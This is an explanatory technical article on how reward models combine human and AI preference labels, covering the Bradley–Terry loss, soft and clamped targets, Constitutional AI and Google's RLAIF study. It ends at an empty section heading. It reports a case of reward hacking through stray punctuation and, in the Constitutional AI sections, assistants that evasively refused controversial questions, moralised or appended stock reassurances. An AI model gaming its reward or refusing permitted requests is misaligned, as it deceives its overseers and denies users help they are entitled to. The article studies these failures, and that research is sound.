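# Weighting mixed human and AI preference labels in reward model training

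## How a reward model learns from human and AI labels

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a response to a prompt a numerical score for quality. Developers of large language models use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot on people's judgments of its answers. These judgments mostly come as preference pairs, each with a prompt, two responses, and a label marking the better one. At first people provided the labels, but language models acting as AI judges now provide many of them too. A developer with both kinds of label has to decide how much each kind should count in training.

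*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the usual pipeline in three stages. First, the developer fine-tunes a pretrained language model on example answers that people wrote. Second, the developer trains the reward model on preference pairs. Third, reinforcement learning changes the language model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Developers use a reward model because many qualities people want in an answer, such as tact or safety, have no single correct form to copy, and because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. The reward model also scores every response the language model generates in the third stage, which would be too many for annotators to score.

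A reward model's mistakes matter because reinforcement learning pushes the language model toward whatever scores well, including things nobody meant to reward. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google study of AI feedback, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) noticed that summaries from their trained models often ended in stray full stops and spaces. They suspected reward hacking, which is behaviour that raises the score without improving the response, and removed the extra symbols before showing the summaries to human raters.

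### Where the labels come from

To collect a human label, a developer shows an annotator a prompt or a conversation with two candidate responses and asks which is better. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) says that many developers use a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no middle and so forces a choice. Developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary one before training, which discards the strength of the preference. The result is a hard label, which names one response as better with no degree of certainty.

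An AI judge can supply a probability as well as a choice. In the Google study, the prompt to the judge starts with instructions, sometimes adds a few worked examples, then gives the text and the two candidates, and ends with a phrase such as "Preferred Response=". Lee and colleagues take the log-probabilities that the judge assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token and convert them into two probabilities that sum to one, such as 0.6 and 0.4. They run each pair twice, swapping the order of the candidates, and average the results. The averaged probability can serve as a soft target, which is a label between 0 and 1. In one variant, the judge first writes out its reasons, and the researchers add these to the prompt before taking the probabilities. Many judges today instead reason in text and then name a winner, which gives a hard label.

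People can also produce soft targets if several of them label the same pair. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses the fraction of annotators who prefer the first response as the target, because a majority vote would erase the information in their disagreement. Each extra annotator adds to the labeling cost.

Developers also use AI judges because they cost less. Lambert puts a single human preference label at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and an AI label at under a cent. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) combines 45,000 pairs labelled by users of the model-comparison site Arena with 110,000 different pairs labelled by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. At Lambert's prices, the human labels would cost at least $45,000 and the AI labels less than $1,100. Companies also mix human and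 AI data, but Lambert notes that the balance between the two behind the latest models is not public.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

Almost all reward models train on one loss, which goes back to a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Let $r(x, y)$ be the score the reward model gives to response $y$ for prompt $x$. The reward gap is the score of the first response minus the score of the second:

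$$\Delta = r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)$$

The logistic function turns this gap into a probability that the first response is the preferred one:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}$$

A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change it. A score of 3 is therefore meaningful only relative to the score of another response to the same prompt.

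With a hard label for the first response, the Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that label:

$$\ell_{\text{hard}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta)$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses score the same, 0.13 when the preferred response scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower. A developer takes a pretrained language model, replaces its output layer with one that returns a single score, and trains the whole network to lower the average loss. Liu and colleagues point out that if only the last layer were trained, this would be ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

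With a soft target $p$ for the first response, the loss splits between the two possible outcomes:

$$\ell_{\text{soft}} = -p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1 - p) \log\bigl(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\bigr)$$

Setting $p = 1$ recovers the hard-label loss. Lee and colleagues write the loss as a cross-entropy on the softmax of the two scores, which is equivalent because the softmax of two numbers is the logistic function of their difference.

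Training follows the gradient, so the derivative of the loss in the reward gap shows what each label does to the model. The slope of $\log \sigma(\Delta)$ is $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$, and the slope of $\log(1 - \sigma(\Delta))$ is $-\sigma(\Delta)$. Hence

$$\frac{d\ell}{d\Delta} = -p\bigl(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\bigr) + (1 - p)\,\sigma(\Delta) = \sigma(\Delta) - p$$

The gradient is the predicted probability minus the target. When the model predicts less than $p$, training widens the gap in favour of the first response; when it predicts more than $p$, training narrows the gap. The two balance where $\sigma(\Delta) = p$, and solving for the gap gives

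$$\Delta^* = \log \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

For $p = 0.7$, the best gap is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. It is about 0.41 for $p = 0.6$, 2.2 for $p = 0.9$, and 0 for a tie ($p = 0.5$). A hard label ($p = 1$) has no best gap because the formula goes to infinity. Training on a hard label keeps widening the gap, though more and more weakly as the gap grows.

Many hard labels together act like soft labels, so they do not push a reward model toward infinite confidence. If ten annotators label the same pair and seven choose the first response, their ten hard labels have the same average gradient as one soft target of 0.7, because the loss is linear in $p$. The loss-minimizing reward gap is therefore also the same, 0.85. One hard label on each of many similar pairs has much the same effect, spread over the pairs.

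Rounding an AI judge's probabilities to hard labels breaks this pattern. Suppose the judge gives the first response a 0.6 probability of being better in each of a thousand similar pairs. Training on these probabilities as soft targets pushes the reward gap between the responses toward 0.41. If the developer rounds them instead, all thousand labels favor the first response, and the reward model learns that this kind of response always wins. Sampling each label with a 0.6 probability of favoring the first response would keep the average near 0.6.

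Another remedy is label smoothing, which moves every hard label a fixed distance toward 0.5. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), which covers reward models for generated music, applies a smoothing ratio of 0.2 to pairs with pseudo-labels (labels assigned by a model rather than a person) to keep label noise from making the reward model overconfident. Under the usual definition, which spreads the 0.2 evenly over both outcomes, a label of 1 becomes 0.9, and the loss is lowest when the two rewards differ by 2.2. However, smoothing gives doubtful and obvious labels the same target.

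### Two sources in one loss

Once a developer has human and AI pairs together, training minimises a single weighted sum over all of them:

$$L = \sum_i w_i \Bigl[ -p_i \log \sigma(\Delta_i) - (1 - p_i) \log\bigl(1 - \sigma(\Delta_i)\bigr) \Bigr]$$

Driss and colleagues use the hard-label form of this sum, with one weight $w_i$ for each training example. Methods for combining human and AI labels differ in which part of the sum they change.

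The mixing ratio is the share of the training loss that comes from human pairs and from AI pairs. The target $p_i$ can be hard for human pairs and soft for AI pairs, which is natural when people pick one response and a judge returns probabilities. The developer can give all pairs from one source the same weight, called a source weight, or weight each pair separately. A per-pair weight may depend on the judge's confidence. Unlike using that confidence as a soft target, this changes how strongly a pair influences training but not the pair's optimal reward gap. A correction for label errors may change the targets or the loss, or it may set the weights, for instance from each source's flip rate, the probability that the source picks the wrong response. The developer also chooses the order of training. *CMI-RewardBench* trains on its pseudo-labelled pairs first and then on human annotations, so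 that the two kinds of label never appear in the same batch.

The mixing ratio and the source weight look like two separate settings, but in expectation they are one. Let $N_H$ and $N_A$ be the numbers of human and AI pairs, and $L_H$ and $L_A$ the average loss on each. If training draws pairs evenly from the pool and multiplies the loss of every AI pair by $w$, the expected loss is proportional to

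$$N_H L_H + w N_A L_A$$

If training instead draws a human pair with probability $\alpha$ and an AI pair otherwise, and uses no weights, the expected loss is

$$\alpha L_H + (1 - \alpha) L_A$$

The two expressions are the same up to a constant factor whenever

$$\alpha = \frac{N_H}{N_H + w N_A}$$

In the mixture of 45,000 human and 110,000 AI pairs, the human pairs make up 45,000 of 155,000, or 29% of the loss, when both sources have equal weight ($w = 1$). An AI weight of 45,000 / 110,000, or 0.41, gives each source half of the loss, and a weight of about 0.10 gives the human pairs 80%. If a developer pools two datasets without setting weights, the sizes of the datasets determine each source's share.

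A developer can reach an even split by weighting, by drawing human pairs more often, or by discarding AI pairs, and these methods differ in practice even if they are equivalent in expectation. Discarding removes 65,000 of the 110,000 AI pairs. Drawing human pairs more often means that the model sees each one about 2.4 times for every pass through the AI pairs, so it may memorise them. Lambert reports that developers usually train reward models for a single pass to avoid overfitting. Weighting keeps every pair and repeats none, but an average batch of 64 still holds only about 19 human pairs, so half of the gradient comes from fewer than a third of the examples, which makes that half noisier. With an AI weight of 0.41, the weights also add up to about 90,000 instead of 155,000, which can act like a lower learning rate unless the developer rescales them.

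The influence of each source also depends on whether its labels are hard or soft. Human labels make up 29% of the pairs, but that share is a good measure of their influence only when both sources use the same kind of label. Suppose the human labels are hard and every AI label is a soft target of 0.7. At the start of training, when all reward gaps are 0, each human pair has a gradient of size 0.5 and each AI pair has one of size 0.2. The gradient sizes total 22,500 for the 45,000 human pairs and 22,000 for the 110,000 AI pairs, so the two sources have nearly equal influence without any source weighting. These figures change as the gaps grow, but a mixing ratio from an experiment with hard AI labels does not transfer directly to one with soft AI labels.

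### DPO, which replaces the reward gap

Several of the methods for mixing labels were first tried in direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains the language model itself on preference pairs and skips the separate reward model. Its starting point is the last stage of RLHF, where the language model maximises reward minus a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best model $\pi$ for that objective has a known formula, and solving it for the reward gives

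$$r(x, y) = \beta \bigl[ \log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \bigr]$$

The term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. What is left can stand in for the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\Delta_{\text{DPO}} = \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \right]$$

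The gradient in this gap is again the predicted probability minus $p$, and the best gap for a soft target of 0.7 is again 0.85. With $\beta = 0.1$, the log-probability of the first response, relative to the reference model, must then be 8.5 higher than that of the second. Standard DPO gives every pair the same weight, as Lambert notes, so a developer with two label sources faces the same choices as with a reward model. Soft targets, source weights and error corrections carry over by replacing the reward gap with the DPO gap, but the values that worked best for a reward model may not. DPO can widen the gap by making both responses less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further, and Lambert reports that this often happens. A reward model's scores are not probabilities, so training one does not have this side effect.

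### Random and systematic error

Human and AI labels both contain mistakes, and how much harm a mistake does depends on whether it follows a pattern. An annotator who understands the task might still click the wrong button at random on one pair in ten, regardless of what the responses contain. If careful people would choose the first response 70% of the time, this annotator would choose it 66% of the time, and the score gap that best fits the labels would shrink from 0.85 to 0.66. The reward model's predicted preference becomes weaker, but with enough pairs it still reliably scores the better response higher. This holds for any random error rate below one half.

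An AI judge that favours longer answers might give the longer response a preference probability of 0.7 on pairs where people would split evenly. The reward gap that best fits these labels is 0.85 in favour of the longer response. Ten times as many labels would only fix the reward model more firmly at 0.85, because systematic error follows a pattern and does not average out. Reinforcement learning on this reward then produces longer answers. Lambert lists length bias among the known faults of GPT-4 as a judge, along with a preference for text that resembles its own.

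Some patterns in an AI judge's errors don't reach the reward model. Lee and colleagues measured position bias, the tendency to choose a response for the slot it occupies, by asking for each judgment twice with the order swapped. Their smallest judge, PaLM 2 XS, chose the same slot both times on 56% of pairs, compared with 21% for the mid-sized PaLM 2 S and 18% for the large PaLM 2 L. When the large judge stuck to one slot, it was the first 94% of the time, while the smallest stuck to the second 99% of the time. Averaging over both orders largely cancels the bias. Even without averaging, if the order is random, the bias amounts to random error because the reward model isn't given the slot each response came from. The reward model can learn the bias if the order correlates with something visible in the text, for instance if the newer of two models always supplies the first response. Reordering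 doesn't remove a judge's length bias, which the reward model can learn because length is visible in every response.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI data is "low-noise and high-bias". Most ways of weighting the two rest on some version of this idea. If it held strictly, human pairs would be more trustworthy on average and AI pairs would be useful for volume. But people are swayed by length too, which is why Lee and colleagues adjusted their human evaluations for it. Annotators also differ in how noisy they are. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each annotator a reliability $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO) and set the probability of a preference to $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. When the gap $\Delta$ is 2, an annotator with $\beta = 1$ picks the better response 88% of the time, and one with $\beta = 0.5$ picks it only 73% of the time.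 An annotator with low $\beta$ errs mostly on close pairs, whereas one who misclicks is as likely to get an obvious pair wrong as a hard one. Liu and colleagues warn that a reward model trained without accounting for these differences can end up biased, even if all its labels came from people.

Human bias also affects the standard test of a reward model, pairwise accuracy, which is the share of held-out pairs on which the model's scores agree with the human label. Held-out human labels usually come from the same annotators and instructions as the human training labels, so the test favors human-only training, as Lee and colleagues observe of their own results. If those annotators preferred long answers, a reward model that learned to score long answers higher would be more accurate on this test.

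## Human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness in Constitutional AI

Anthropic built the first prominent reward model to learn from both human and AI labels. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) divided the labels by subject. People chose the more helpful of two responses, a language model chose the less harmful of two others, and one reward model trained on both sets of pairs. The team called this reward model a "hybrid" preference model. They used only AI labels for harm because they wanted to show what a developer could do without human ones.

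*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier Anthropic assistant whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels all came from humans. The assistant often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic attributed this to its crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive answers. With an AI judge that follows written principles, Anthropic could change its definition of harmlessness by rewriting the principles and relabelling the pairs, without collecting new human labels.

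### From a multiple-choice question to a soft target

The human-labeled data contained 135,296 helpfulness pairs. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and at each turn picked the more helpful and honest of two responses. In the earlier study, the researchers dropped pairs where the worker gave the weakest available preference and gave the rest hard labels of equal weight. The labels were noisy, as Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

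The AI-labelled data held 182,831 harmlessness pairs, one for each prompt meant to provoke harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of these prompts and a language model wrote the other 140,335. The responses came from a model that Anthropic had already trained to be less harmful. The researchers had a helpful assistant answer the prompts, criticise its answers in light of a written principle and rewrite them, producing four revisions per prompt. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions and on ordinary helpful answers.

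A pretrained language model was the AI judge. Its prompt contained a few worked examples, followed by the conversation, one principle, the two responses marked (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". The team wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each pair of responses. One was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Another was to avoid answers that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". The team judged informally that drawing on all 16 made the reward model more robust than using the same principle for every pair.

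From the judge's log-probabilities for the two options, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$, the team computed a soft target for (A) by the same normalisation as in the Google study:

$$p = \frac{e^{\ell_A}}{e^{\ell_A} + e^{\ell_B}}$$

If $\ell_A = -1.2$ and $\ell_B = -2.6$, the judge gives (A) a probability of 0.30 and (B) 0.07, and the soft target $p$ for (A) is 0.80. The ratio $p/(1-p)$ equals $e^{\ell_A - \ell_B}$, so the loss is smallest when the reward gap is $\ell_A - \ell_B$, or 1.4 here. The reward model therefore learns to reproduce the difference between the judge's two log-probabilities.

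This is only desirable if the judge is well calibrated, meaning that the answers it rates 80% likely are right about 80% of the time. Bai and colleagues checked this on 438 comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness and found the judge reasonably well calibrated. On the same questions, they compared AI judges with reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The judges improved with size, and the trend suggested that judges with more than 52 billion parameters would be competitive with those reward models.

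### Soft, hard and clamped targets

When the judge answered directly, soft targets led to "much better results" than hard labels. The researchers suspected this was because the soft targets were fairly well calibrated. They list the finding among strategies that helped "qualitatively" and give no figures, so it is weaker evidence than a measured ablation.

Constitutional AI also tested chain-of-thought labelling, in which the judge reasons in text before it answers. It replaced the pretrained judge with a helpful assistant, which typically writes better reasoning, and prompted the assistant with "Let's think step-by-step". Reasoning made the larger judges more accurate on the 438 questions but left their probabilities less useful. The reasoning usually names a winner before the final answer, so the answer's probability comes out close to 0 or 1.

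A developer can get a soft target from a reasoning judge by having it reason about the same pair several times. If four of five attempts favour (A), the target is 0.8, but each label then takes five passes of reasoning. The team instead clamped the probabilities, moving any value outside a chosen range to the nearest end of that range. Clamping to 20–80% slightly improved the results, and clamping to 40–60% improved them further. The team used the 40–60% range for its main results. Without clamping, the assistants learned to give more extreme responses.

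Clamping reduces the best reward gap. The formula gives a gap of 4.6 for a target of 0.99, 1.39 for a target of 0.8, and only 0.41 for a target of 0.6. Nearly all the raw probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so nearly all the clamped targets must have been 0.4 or 0.6. For these pairs, clamping to 40–60% has almost the same effect as label smoothing with a ratio of 0.8, four times the ratio in *CMI-RewardBench*.

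Overconfident targets do little harm if the judge's errors are random. Suppose a judge gives its choice a probability of 0.99 but picks the wrong response in one pair out of five, at random. Across many similar pairs, the wrong labels lower the average target for the better response to 0.79. The best reward gap is then 1.35, close to the 1.39 that a perfectly calibrated judge would have given.

Systematic errors don't cancel in this way. Suppose careful people would prefer a reassuring, moralising refusal to a plain one 70% of the time, but the judge always gives it a probability of 0.99. The reward gap becomes 4.6 instead of 0.85, so the reward model overstates a modest preference more than fivefold. Reinforcement learning then strongly rewards the policy for moralising wherever it can. A clamped target of 0.6 gives a gap of 0.41, which understates the preference but has the right sign.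 Understating is probably the safer error when reinforcement learning will optimise the reward heavily.

Bai and colleagues found that, even with moderate targets, assistants trained too long with reinforcement learning could respond too harshly to harmful prompts or add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers. Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

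Clamping also reduces the influence of the AI labels relative to the human labels, as soft targets do in general. If every pair had the same weight, as in Anthropic's earlier study, and every AI target was 0.4 or 0.6, an AI pair's gradient at the start of training was a fifth the size of a human pair's. In that case, human pairs made up 43% of the pool but supplied about 79% of the total gradient size.

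### What the results show about the labels

Crowdworkers compared the trained assistants by chatting with two at once and choosing between their responses at each turn. The researchers collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 snapshots of their models. They converted these into Elo scores, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. At a given level of helpfulness, the assistants trained with AI harmlessness labels scored as more harmless than those trained with human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Chain-of-thought labelling made the assistant slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

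These results show that the whole pipeline worked, and that a developer could match or beat its own earlier assistant without human harm labels. They don't show that the AI labels were better than human ones, because several other things changed too:

- **The starting model.** Reinforcement learning with AI labels began from the model fine-tuned on revisions, which was already less harmful. The comparison assistants began from a plain pretrained model.
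- **The pairs.** The AI judge labelled 182,831 new pairs, with responses from the same model that reinforcement learning would start from. The earlier human dataset had only about 44,000 harmlessness pairs, with responses from older models.
- **The instructions.** The crowdworkers who labelled the earlier harmlessness pairs picked the more *harmful* response at each turn, so that they could explore the model's failures. Their labels showed what to avoid but gave little guidance on what a thoughtful refusal looks like.
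- **The test.** For the final comparisons, Anthropic told raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. It hadn't given this instruction to the people whose labels trained the comparison assistant, and it also recruited the raters through a different company.

The change in instructions had a visible effect. The researchers also trained a language model to rate harmfulness from 0 to 4 and applied it to 256 responses to each of 64 held-out prompts. By this measure, the assistant trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness became less harmful as training went on, but its harmlessness Elo score fell in the later stages. The researchers suspect that it was becoming more evasive, which the new raters marked down. Part of the AI-labelled assistants' lead may therefore come from the new instructions, which favoured the behaviour described in those assistants'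 principles and penalised the evasiveness that the old human labels had encouraged.

Some comparisons hold most of the pipeline fixed. All the reinforcement learning runs used the same training prompts, and the tests of soft, hard and clamped targets changed only the form of the AI labels. The comparison between direct and chain-of-thought labelling is less controlled, because the judge also changed from a pretrained model to a helpful assistant. Anthropic did not run the experiment needed to isolate the effect of the label source, which would have required collecting human labels for the same 182,831 pairs under the same principles, then training a second reward model and assistant from the same starting points. Google's study of summarization, covered in the next section, comes closer to this design.

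### Dividing the labels by subject

People and the AI judge never label the same pair, so their labels can't contradict each other. If they labelled a shared pool, a person might prefer full instructions for picking a lock while the judge preferred a refusal. The two hard labels would then cancel out, and the reward model would learn no preference between the responses. Dividing the pairs by subject also lets the developer use each labeller where they trust it more, and it spares people from labelling harmful text.

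The conflict can still arise between pairs, as when a helpfulness label favors full instructions for one request and a harmlessness label favors refusing a similar one. In Anthropic's all-human study, reward models trained on only one kind of label did much worse than chance on the other. Bai and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on both may learn to classify the prompt and then score the response by the standard for that kind of prompt. They varied the mixture in steps of 10%, keeping the total at 42,000 pairs, and found that larger models performed better on any given mixture. They also multiplied the harmlessness loss by a factor $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in their smallest model, with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in the largest, with 52 billion.

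More recent work on small models has found a larger drop in accuracy. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models on Anthropic's published human labels. They trained six architectures from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families on helpfulness labels only, harmlessness labels only and both, with three random seeds for each combination. The table gives average accuracy on some of their tests.

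| Test | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers refusal of dangerous requests | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |
| Prefers refusal of offensive requests | 99.0% | 18.7% | 87.0% |
| Prefers an answer to safe requests that look unsafe | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |
| Prefers the better answer to ordinary instructions (easy set) | 17.8% | 87.4% | 88.4% |

The mixed models kept nearly all their skill on ordinary instructions but lost much of it on dangerous requests. Even when a mixed model made the right choice, its reward gaps were smaller than those of the single-subject models. Shared neurons may be the cause. About half of the neurons most active for one subject were also among the most active for the other, compared with the 30% expected by chance. Switching off these shared neurons in the mixed models cut accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests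 and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons specific to one subject lowered it by at most about 1 point. Every label came from people, so mixing human and AI labels did not cause this interference. A hybrid reward model would face it too, though Anthropic's results suggest that it shrinks as models get larger.

Because humans label only helpfulness and the AI labels only harmlessness, the effect of the label source can't be separated from the effect of the subject. If the reward model overvalues moralising refusals, the AI judge's preferences may be to blame, or any labeller of harmlessness might have taught it the same thing. Anthropic's earlier assistant, trained entirely on human labels, went through a stage in which it recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. That closely resembles the stock reassurance of the later assistants, so at least some of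 the problem probably comes from training too hard on harmlessness, whoever supplies the labels.

The same confusion affects the source weight. If a developer distrusts the AI judge and halves the weight of its pairs, the weight of harmlessness also halves, and the reward model may start to prefer compliance with dangerous requests. When each source labels a different subject, the source weight and Anthropic's $\lambda$ are the same number. Standard tests don't separate the two either. Held-out harmlessness labels from the same judge measure only how well the reward model copies that judge, and without human labels on harmlessness pairs the developer can't estimate the judge's flip rate. A developer could fix this cheaply by having people and the judge both label a few thousand pairs from each subject.

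### Published practice since 2025

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety when building its reasoning model. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 preference pairs that DeepSeek created by prompting its own language model, DeepSeek-V3, whereas Anthropic had used human labels for helpfulness. The safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with responses marked "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines. It used a pointwise loss, which classifies one response at a time and needs no pairs. DeepSeek assigned each general query to either the helpfulness or the safety dataset. Separate models keep the two subjects from competing for the same neurons, but a query assigned to the wrong dataset could get a score from the wrong model.

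For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a single reward model on a split much like Anthropic's, combining two sets of human preferences, HelpSteer3 and a subset of votes from Arena, with a synthetic blend of safety data. The generative reward model writes an analysis of two responses, then scores each for helpfulness from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair from 1 to 6. NVIDIA trained it by reinforcement learning rather than with the Bradley–Terry loss, penalizing the distance between its scores and the labels. Every example, human or synthetic, needs a grade on the same scales. NVIDIA also showed the model each pair in both orders to prevent position bias.

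Anthropic has said less about its current mixture. In January 2026 it published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour it intends for Claude. The document replaces a list of separate principles with explanations of the reasons behind them. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that it had used Constitutional AI since 2023 and that its approach had "evolved significantly". Claude now uses the document to write several kinds of synthetic training data, including rankings of possible responses. Because the document covers helpfulness as well as ethics and safety, these rankings could extend AI labels beyond harmlessness. Anthropic gave no label counts or mixing ratio, and did not say whether people still supply the helpfulness labels.

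## Human, AI and pooled labels compared in Google's summarization study

Google's study of AI feedback compared human and AI labels on the same preference pairs, which Constitutional AI did not do. Lee and colleagues took pairs that people had already labelled, had an AI judge label them too, and trained a separate reward model on each set of labels. They then trained a language model against each reward model and asked people to rate the results. In a smaller experiment in an appendix, they also pooled the two kinds of label. The study first circulated in 2023 and appeared in final form in 2024, so its models are far behind current ones.

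### One set of pairs with two sets of labels

The study covered summarization, helpful conversation and harmless conversation. For summarization, it used OpenAI's 92,000 comparisons of Reddit post summaries. For each conversation task, it used over 40,000 training pairs with Anthropic's public human labels. The AI judge was PaLM 2 L, the largest PaLM 2 model in the study. Its labels were soft targets averaged over both orders of each pair, while the human labels were hard. Both reward models and the policy (the language model that reinforcement learning trains) started as copies of the much smaller PaLM 2 XS.

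The two reward models therefore saw the same prompts and responses and differed mainly in their labels. In summarization, they also had different starting points. The AI-trained one began from a model already fine-tuned on summaries and the human-trained one from the plain model, because the team chose the starting point that suited each better. Swapping the starting points lowered accuracy by about one point in each case.

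The table lists the reward models' pairwise accuracy on held-out human labels and the human ratings of the policies. For the first two tasks, the rating is how often people preferred the policy to the baseline, a model without reinforcement learning. For the third, it is the share of responses that people judged harmless, which was 64% for the baseline.

| Task | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy, AI labels | Policy rating, human labels | Policy rating, AI labels |
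|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 79.3% | 74.2% | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful conversation | 76.0% | 67.8% | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless conversation | 72.1% | 69.7% | 76% | 88% |

The human-trained reward model was more accurate on every task, by 2.4 to 8.2 points, but the policy trained with it was never clearly better. The two policies did not differ significantly on summarization or helpful conversation, and when raters compared them directly, they chose the AI-trained policy 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful conversation. On harmlessness, the AI-trained policy scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's crowdworkers had picked the more harmful response in the harmlessness pairs, which may have hurt the human-trained policy.

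Length explains part of the two trained policies' gain over the baseline, but not the tie between them. Their summaries averaged 164 and 161 characters, against 132 for the baseline, and raters tend to like longer summaries. Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression of the raters' choices on the length ratio and used it to predict win rates for summaries of equal length. The win rates over the baseline fell to 59% for the AI-trained policy and 61% for the human-trained one.

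The way the researchers chose policies may have made the human-trained and AI-trained ones look more alike. Reinforcement learning produces many intermediate versions of a policy, and the researchers picked the final one partly by asking a language model how often each version's responses beat the baseline's. Human-trained policies were therefore selected partly on an AI's judgment before any person rated them. The researchers also noticed that the human-trained policy sometimes invented details, such as the age of a post's author, while the AI-trained one sometimes wrote run-on sentences. A blind rating of 70 examples showed no significant difference in quality.

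Later surveys treat the result with some caution. Liu and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback on tasks like these, but they name the effect of the judge's bias on later training as a key question. Lambert calls the evidence on preference data mixed. Agreement between AI and human labels depends heavily on the judge and the task. PaLM 2 L agreed with people on 78% of summary pairs, though Google's team measured this only on pairs where the annotators had been very confident. The judge that Driss and colleagues used agreed with users on only 68% of pairs in the Arena mixture.

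### The pooled reward model

For the pooled experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on a human-labeled dataset and an AI-labeled dataset together, then trained a summarization policy against it. People preferred this policy to the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a policy trained on human labels alone. The difference was not significant. When raters compared the two policies directly, they chose the pooled one 48% of the time, which the researchers count as a tie.

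After adjusting for length, the win rate over the baseline was 61% for the pooled policy and 67% for the human-only policy. The pooled policy's win rate in the direct comparison also dropped to 46%. These results all lean toward human labels alone, but they aren't independent evidence because they come from the same ratings.

The experiment was too small to establish or rule out a difference of this size. Detecting a difference between true win rates of 71% and 74%, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, takes about 3,500 independent comparisons per policy. The whole study collected ratings on about 2,000 prompts across all its tasks and experiments, with three raters per prompt. Ratings also varied between sessions. A policy trained with the same judge and labelling prompt beat the baseline 71% of the time in the main experiment and 67% in another, a larger gap than that between pooled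 and human-only training.

The appendix is unclear about which pairs the AI judge labelled. It first describes drawing random Reddit posts and having the human-trained policy and the baseline write new summaries, which suggests that the judge labelled new pairs. But in the next step, PaLM 2 L labels OpenAI's preference dataset, whose pairs people had already labelled. The appendix doesn't report the number of AI labels, their weight in the loss, or the pooled reward model's accuracy.

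The result would mean different things under these two readings. Suppose the judge relabelled the old pairs, and each pair entered the loss twice at equal weight, once with a hard human label and once with a soft AI target $p$. If the person chose the first response, the average target is $(1 + p)/2$. When the judge agrees with $p = 0.8$, the average is 0.9 and the reward gap that minimizes the loss is 2.2. When it disagrees with $p = 0.3$, the average is 0.65 and that gap is 0.62. The average never falls below one half, so the AI label can weaken the human label on a single pair but can't overturn it. Pooling would then act much like label smoothing that is stronger on pairs where the judge disagrees. The reward model would see no new prompts or responses, so a result close to human-only training would be unsurprising.

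If the judge labelled new pairs instead, the pooled reward model had more text to learn from, so a tie is more disappointing. The new pairs may also have introduced a bias. Summaries from the human-trained policy were longer than the baseline's, so a judge that mostly preferred them would have trained the reward model partly to favour longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered the pooled policy's result by 10 points and the human-only policy's by 7, which is weak support for this explanation.

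Lee and colleagues suggest two setups that might work better. The first would train on AI feedback as a warm-up, then collect human labels on the resulting policy's responses and continue training with those, so people would judge responses that are already fairly good. The second would collect far more AI labels than human ones, since they estimated that an AI label costs \$0.06 and a human label \$0.67. Whether the second setup helps depends on the AI judge's bias.

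### The best AI share under bias

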